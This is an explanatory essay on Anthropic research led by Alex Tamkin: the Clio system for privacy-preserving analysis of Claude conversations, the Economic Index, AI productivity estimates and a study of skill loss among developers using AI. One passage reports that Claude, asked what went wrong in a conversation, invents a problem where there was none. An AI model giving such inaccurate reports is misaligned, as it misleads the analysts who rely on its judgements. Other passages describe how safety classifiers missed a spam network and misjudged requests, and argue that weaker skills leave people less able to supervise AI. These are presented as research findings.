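Anthropic's conversations with users contained information about what people use language models for, but there were far too many for staff to read, and reading them would have invaded people's privacy. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) had Claude read them instead. Tamkin proposed the idea, built the first version with Ganguli, and led the analysis and writing. Miles McCain built the version that could handle millions of conversations and ran most of the experiments.

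Clio first extracts attributes from each conversation, which the paper calls facets. Ordinary code computes simple ones, such as the number of messages. A small, cheap model extracts broader ones, such as what the user wants, with instructions to leave out anything private. In one example from WildChat, a public collection of chats, someone wants a caption for a video on why small businesses should use video marketing. The model's one-sentence summary mentions a caption about digital marketing for small businesses, so some detail is lost even at this stage.

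Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to summaries with similar meanings. A standard method called k-means then sorts the summaries into groups, or clusters. It assigns each summary to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. In a large dataset, $k$ can be in the thousands.

Clio discards any cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining cluster, a larger model reads a sample of the summaries and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. A model then checks each description and removes the cluster if any private details remain.

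Finally, Clio groups the clusters into broader ones. The video caption falls under "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", then under social media content, and then under digital marketing. Analysts can browse the result as a map or a tree. The estimated cost of processing 100,000 conversations was about $49.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing, and did nearly as well in its worst language, Georgian, as in English. Its accuracy was lower, at 84%, on a second set about harmful topics, partly because Claude was evasive about such material. The test was somewhat easier than real use because Clio received the list of broad topics in advance. Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged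 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations that covered several subjects.

The privacy audit used 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of them contained private information, which the researchers defined broadly enough to include anything that could identify a 15-person business. The share fell to about 1.5% in the summaries, and no cluster description contained private information. The auditor was a model, though it had been right on 98% of a set of difficult test cases. Clio has no formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can affect the output. Tamkin and colleagues thought differential privacy was too hard to apply to free text.

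The privacy protections also reduce detail. The minimum cluster sizes hide rare uses, even serious ones, and the filters can remove discussions of some public figures and organisations.

### What people use Claude for

The first public results covered a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude, and left out business customers. Developing web and mobile apps was the largest category, with just over 10% of conversations. Writing, research and education were also common, with several categories at 6 to 10% each. Smaller clusters included interpreting dreams, managing traffic flow and having Claude run games of Dungeons & Dragons. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about elderly care.

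Two public datasets showed different patterns of AI use. Many WildChat users wanted prompts for an image generator, and LMSYS-Chat-1M users more often tested what the models could or would do. Clio helped Anthropic understand its own users much better and later supplied the data for the Economic Index.

Clio was also good at finding misuse, but Anthropic switches off some of the privacy protections for this purpose. Safety staff see clusters of any size, without the final privacy check, and can trace them to individual accounts. Only a few people have this access, and Anthropic doesn't ban anyone on the basis of a cluster alone. Still, the reassuring results of the privacy audit apply only to Clio's use in research.

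In one case, Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, spread over many accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but they came from a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to produce spam. Field reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers, the models that flag harmful conversations, had missed the network. The company banned it after an investigation. Clio also exposed several accounts reselling access to Claude and a network producing sexual role-play.

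To look for other weaknesses, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with how often the classifiers flagged each cluster. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with a CV, questions about computer security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. The comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, which is reasonable but risky. On 200 conversations, Claude's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with human reviewers' ratings.

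Companies rarely publish failures like these, and McCain told Field he was surprised that Anthropic could be so open about them. He also described Clio's main limit, which is that it covers conversations but not their consequences. Clio can count the people who ask for help with a job application, but it can't determine whether they send it or get the job. McCain said the team is "left to sort of guess" at the effect on society.

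### Who gets to ask the questions?

Anthropic holds the conversations, chooses what to ask about them and decides what to publish. In Guo's article for MIT Technology Review, *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says of such company reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public project that collects and analyses real conversations with AI. Anyone can access such collections, but the people whose conversations they contain may not resemble Claude's users.

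Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies using Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. The groups were a Stanford lab that studies language and society, an Oxford psychology lab, and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's societal impacts team, which Tamkin had left by then, ran the pilot.

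Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers received only the clusters and counts. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, information that would help people misuse Claude, company secrets and accuracy, but had no other say in the findings. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks (those that affect others or are hard to undo) in over half of conversations, whereas earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. The Oxford group's early results link Claude's behaviour to users' moods, and show that Claude's refusals and disagreement go together with pushback from the user.

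The pilot shows that outsiders can choose the questions, but Anthropic still controls the data. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company picked groups it already knew and trusted. Staff read every cluster before handing it over, and edited or removed 2 to 3% of them in each study. They also dropped one of the Oxford group's questions because they suspected its wording had produced misleading clusters. Nobody outside the company could check that judgement against the conversations.

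The same appendix contains warnings about the tool. When asked what went wrong in a conversation, Claude will report a problem even if there wasn't one. The accuracy figures from 2024 apply only to identifying a conversation's topic, not to judging Claude's behaviour or the user's feelings. Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, so Anthropic advises against using cluster sizes to measure how common something is.

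Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results, and they failed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) nevertheless doubt that layered safeguards are enough without a formal guarantee, and argue that the audit should have assumed a more capable attacker. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially in future studies, which should improve privacy but will hide more of the rarer uses. It found the pilot slow and expensive, and has not yet decided how far to expand it.

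## What did he find about AI, work and learning?

Clio could show what people asked Claude for, but not which jobs those requests belonged to, how much time Claude saved or what people learned. Tamkin studied these questions next. He and his colleagues found that people used Claude for some of the tasks in many occupations but for most of the tasks in very few, and that they used it far more for software work than for any other kind. By Claude's own estimates, it cut the time for a typical task by about 80%, though that figure is probably too high. In an experiment, software developers who had AI help while learning a new tool understood it less well afterwards than those who didn't, and were not clearly faster.

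### Matching conversations to jobs

The Anthropic Economic Index began in February 2025 with a study that Tamkin and Kunal Handa led jointly. Tamkin proposed the idea and led the design of the methods and analysis, and Handa led the experiments. Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks, because a machine may take over some and leave the rest. O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists nearly 20,000 such tasks, and earlier researchers had used it to predict which ones language models could do. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) instead counted the tasks people were already using Claude for.

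A small model first removed conversations unrelated to any occupation. The list of tasks was too long to fit in a prompt, so the researchers used Clio to arrange it as a tree, with 12 broad categories at the top, 474 narrower ones below and the O\*NET tasks at the bottom. Claude chose the best branch at each level until it reached a single task. If several occupations shared that task, the researchers divided the conversation equally among them. They checked 150 conversations by hand and found the final task acceptable in 86% of cases.

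Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of use, although they employ only about 4% of US workers. Arts, design and media came next with 10.3%. Use was highest for fairly well-paid jobs such as programming. It was low for both waiters and anaesthetists, probably because much of their work is physical.

In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, but only 4% of occupations reached three quarters. For physical therapists, for example, the share was 25%. People used Claude for the job's research and patient education, but not for hands-on treatment.

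The 36% measures how widely people's requests range across the economy, but it is a poor measure of how deeply any profession has adopted AI. A task counted as soon as it appeared in 15 conversations from five accounts, in a sample of a million. Someone planning their own diet counted towards the work of dietitians, and about 23% of the conversations had nothing to do with the user's job. So the result for physical therapists doesn't mean that a quarter of their work involves AI, or even that they were the ones asking.

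The sample was also narrower than the study's subtitle "Evidence from Millions of Claude Conversations" suggests. The main results come from one million conversations in a single week of December 2024, none of them from business customers. The total of more than four million seems to be the sum of the samples for five separate analyses.

### Augmentation and automation

Handa and colleagues also had Claude sort conversations by how people worked with it. They counted a conversation as automation if the user handed over a task with little further input, or passed error messages back to Claude until the code worked. They counted it as augmentation if the user refined a piece of work with Claude, asked for explanations, or had Claude check something the user had made. By this measure, 57% of use was augmentation and 43% was automation.

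The researchers note that people may edit Claude's answers after leaving the chat, so the true share of augmentation could be higher. But counting a chat as augmentation can also overstate the user's contribution. If someone asks for a marketing strategy and then tells Claude to add concrete metrics, the chat counts as augmentation even if Claude writes every word, because the classification is based on how much back-and-forth there was, which only roughly indicates who did the thinking.

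Tamkin led the next major report, from September 2025, with Ruth Appel and Peter McCrory. It introduced a usage index that divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Use per person was much higher in rich countries. The report also covered businesses that connect their own software to Claude through its API. Anthropic classed 77% of this business use as automation, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai, its chat service. Part of the difference arises because a program that sends requests in bulk often has no person available to discuss the answers.

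On Claude.ai, automation had overtaken augmentation by August 2025, at roughly 49% to 47%. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that augmentation led again by November, at 52% to 45%. They suggest that new features, such as memory and file creation, encouraged people to work more closely with Claude. Appel, Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory led the report, and Tamkin was one of four other authors.

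Anthropic has continued the series since Tamkin moved to the alignment team. Augmentation rose slightly again in Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), to 53% of Claude.ai conversations according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. The main text of Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) gives no new overall split between augmentation and automation. It reports that a typical chat that produces a blog post involves 13 exchanges, while the typical session that produces one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contains a single human prompt. The Claude.ai split is becoming less informative as more work moves to agents, because it could stay stable despite a large shift towards automation elsewhere.

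### From saved minutes to national growth

The Index treated a report that takes five minutes and one that takes five days as the same kind of task. To measure the difference, Tamkin and McCrory wrote Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). They took 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate two things about each: how long a competent professional would have needed without AI, and how long the user had spent working with Claude. On average, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes, and AI reduced this by about 80%. For a 90-minute task that takes 18 minutes with AI, the saving is

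$$1 - \frac{18}{90} = 0.8$$

Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 real software tasks with known completion times, giving it only a title and a short description of each. The correlation between Claude's ranking of the tasks by length and the true ranking was 0.44. Even the developers, who knew the code, reached only 0.50. Claude tended to guess too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. The results support Claude's estimates of how long tasks take without AI, at least for software. Tamkin and McCrory had no similar test for the time people spent with Claude, which matters just as much in calculating the time saved.

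To get from single tasks to the whole economy, they calculated

$$G = \sum_{o} w_o \sum_{t} f_{o,t} \, \ln\frac{T_{\text{without}}}{T_{\text{with}}}$$

where $w_o$ is an occupation's share of all US wages, $f_{o,t}$ is the share of its working time that goes on task $t$, and the two $T$s are the times without and with AI. Claude estimated the shares of working time too. Tasks that did not appear in the sample counted as zero.

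Suppose the 90-minute task above makes up a fifth of the work in an occupation. The logarithm of 90/18 is about 1.61, so the task adds 0.32 to that occupation's total. If the occupation accounts for 1% of US wages, the task adds 0.0032 to $G$. Tamkin and McCrory added up all such contributions and spread the result over ten years, the time they allowed for everyone to adopt AI. This came to an extra 1.8% a year in labour productivity growth, about equal to the growth rate since 2019. Software developers contributed 19% of the gain.

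If the people in this example kept doing the same mix of work, they would save 16% of their time and could produce about 19% more. The formula gives a gain of about 38%, because using a logarithm assumes that people shift towards whatever has become faster. METR's *Task substitution and uplift* (2026) illustrates the problem with someone who writes both documents and code. When code becomes five times faster to write, the gain is 67% measured on the old mix of work, 200% on the new mix, and 124% in the value of what the person produces. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Tamkin and McCrory's method corresponds to the 124% figure, and it will be too optimistic for jobs in which the slow tasks are essential. They acknowledge this with the example of a home inspector who can write reports faster but still has to travel to every house.

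A more basic objection is that most of the work may happen outside the chat. Someone who spends 18 minutes with Claude and then half an hour checking and correcting the result has saved 47% of the original 90 minutes, not 80%. The prompt told Claude to include time spent elsewhere running code or carrying out suggestions, but Claude could only guess at it. Tamkin and McCrory accept the objection and write that their figures probably overstate current effects somewhat. They also point out that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, including 56%, 26% and 14%, and that one found a slowdown.

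They answer that the estimates are still useful for comparing tasks and tracking changes over time, and should improve as models do. This is reasonable for changes over time but less convincing for comparisons between tasks, since checking a contract presumably takes much longer than checking a recipe. They also say that the 1.8% is not a prediction. It assumes universal adoption, which would make it too high, and no further progress in AI, which would make it too low.

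The estimate had also counted every task as a success. For the January 2026 report, Appel and colleagues had Claude judge how often it succeeded, and found that it succeeded less often on longer tasks. SaaStr's *5 key takeaways from Anthropic's latest Economic Index* gives the revised figures as 1.2 percentage points a year based on Claude.ai and 1.0 based on business use. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, is roughly right for business use, but the Claude.ai figure fell by a third. The revision accounts for failed tasks but not for the unseen time spent checking successful ones.

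In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR has since borrowed the comparison of times with and without AI to estimate how much time individual people save with coding agents.

### Learning with an assistant

Saving time on a task is less attractive if people learn less from doing it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when they use AI. The participants were 52 software developers, most of them professionals or freelancers, who had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. This kind of programming lets a program do other work while it waits for something to finish. Shen did the research as part of Anthropic's fellows programme.

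Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, using written instructions and web search. A random half also had an AI assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution on request. Afterwards, both groups took a quiz without AI.

Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping the control group from using AI. In the first two pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

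The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is fairly large (0.74 standard deviations) and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code), though Shen and Tamkin had not planned the breakdown by question type in advance. The developers without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and had to solve them on their own. Shen and Tamkin think this is how those developers learned more.

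The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). But AI may still have saved time, since everyone with it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. In the last pilot study, AI users had been significantly faster, partly because the others got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints to better test how well people learned Trio, but the hints also removed some of the assistant's advantage.

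Some participants also spent up to 11 minutes in total on their questions. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
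| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Only the comparison between the two main groups shows cause and effect, because participants were randomly assigned to have the assistant or not, so the groups should have been alike in other respects. Those who had it chose how to use it, so the table isn't a reliable basis for advice. People who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers, and might have scored well however they used the assistant. The groups in the table are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. To find out whether asking for explanations protects learning, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an assistant that explains or one that only writes code.

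Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, makes the same point about self-selection and describes a school mathematics trial that comes close to this design. Bastani and colleagues studied about a thousand pupils. Those given an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than the control group on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Those given a version that offered hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss on the exam. This trial is better evidence than the table that an assistant's design matters, though it tested teenagers in a different subject.

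### Skill and supervision

Shen and Tamkin's main reason for concern is that people need skill to supervise AI. If AI writes most of the code, the people checking it must be able to read it, find errors and judge its design. Earlier research found that junior developers gain the most speed from AI, and they are also the ones who still have to learn these skills. Companies could therefore come to depend on human checks while the people doing them become less capable. The problem grows as models improve and their work becomes harder to judge.

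The weakness in debugging fits this argument, but the experiment didn't test supervision directly. Participants didn't have to find mistakes in AI-written code, and a quiz on an unfamiliar library is only a rough substitute for that task.

Anthropic has also had to explain how the result fits with the 80% time saving. Its summary says the productivity study covered people who already had the relevant skills, while the experiment covered people learning something new. This may well be the reason, but the productivity study had no information about users' skills, and some of its 100,000 conversations must have come from people who were learning.

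### Critics and follow-ups

Two days after the paper came out, the software engineer Sean Goedecke complained in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people were treating it as proof that AI makes you "slower and dumber", and he questioned whether it shows that. The paper's data give some reason to doubt that AI makes people slower. Participants who pasted in the assistant's code were the fastest, while those who retyped it by hand took about as long as people without AI and scored no better on the quiz than those who pasted.

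Engineer's Codex, a site for programmers, accepts that the finding matters but argues that the study's design limits how far it generalizes. Shen and Tamkin concede much of this. They tested people on one library, within about an hour, and the participants had no need to use it again. A quiz taken minutes after a task may not predict what someone can do after a year in a job.

Shen and Tamkin also expected coding agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require even less of the user. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 54 computer science students, who built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent's users did better on the task but much worse on questions about their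 own code. When all the students then extended their code without the agent, its former users did slightly better, apparently because they started with more complete programs, but they did worse after adjustment for that head start. The students still preferred the agent. These results fit Shen and Tamkin's prediction, although the study measured whether students understood a particular program, which is narrower than whether they had learned a skill.

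Evidence over longer periods is weaker and more mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose practice showed signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this was not true among users who qualified for elite contests. AI use was not randomly assigned, so strong programmers may use it differently. Some experiments find a benefit. In one that Fan reviews, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among people who had used it to explain concepts.

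Fan argues that the Economic Index cannot settle the matter because it records how people use AI, not what they can do without it. Anthropic has started asking users directly. In the survey for its June 2026 report, 68% of respondents said they learn more with AI, and those who delegated the most were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic warns that these are self-assessments and don't rule out a loss of skill.
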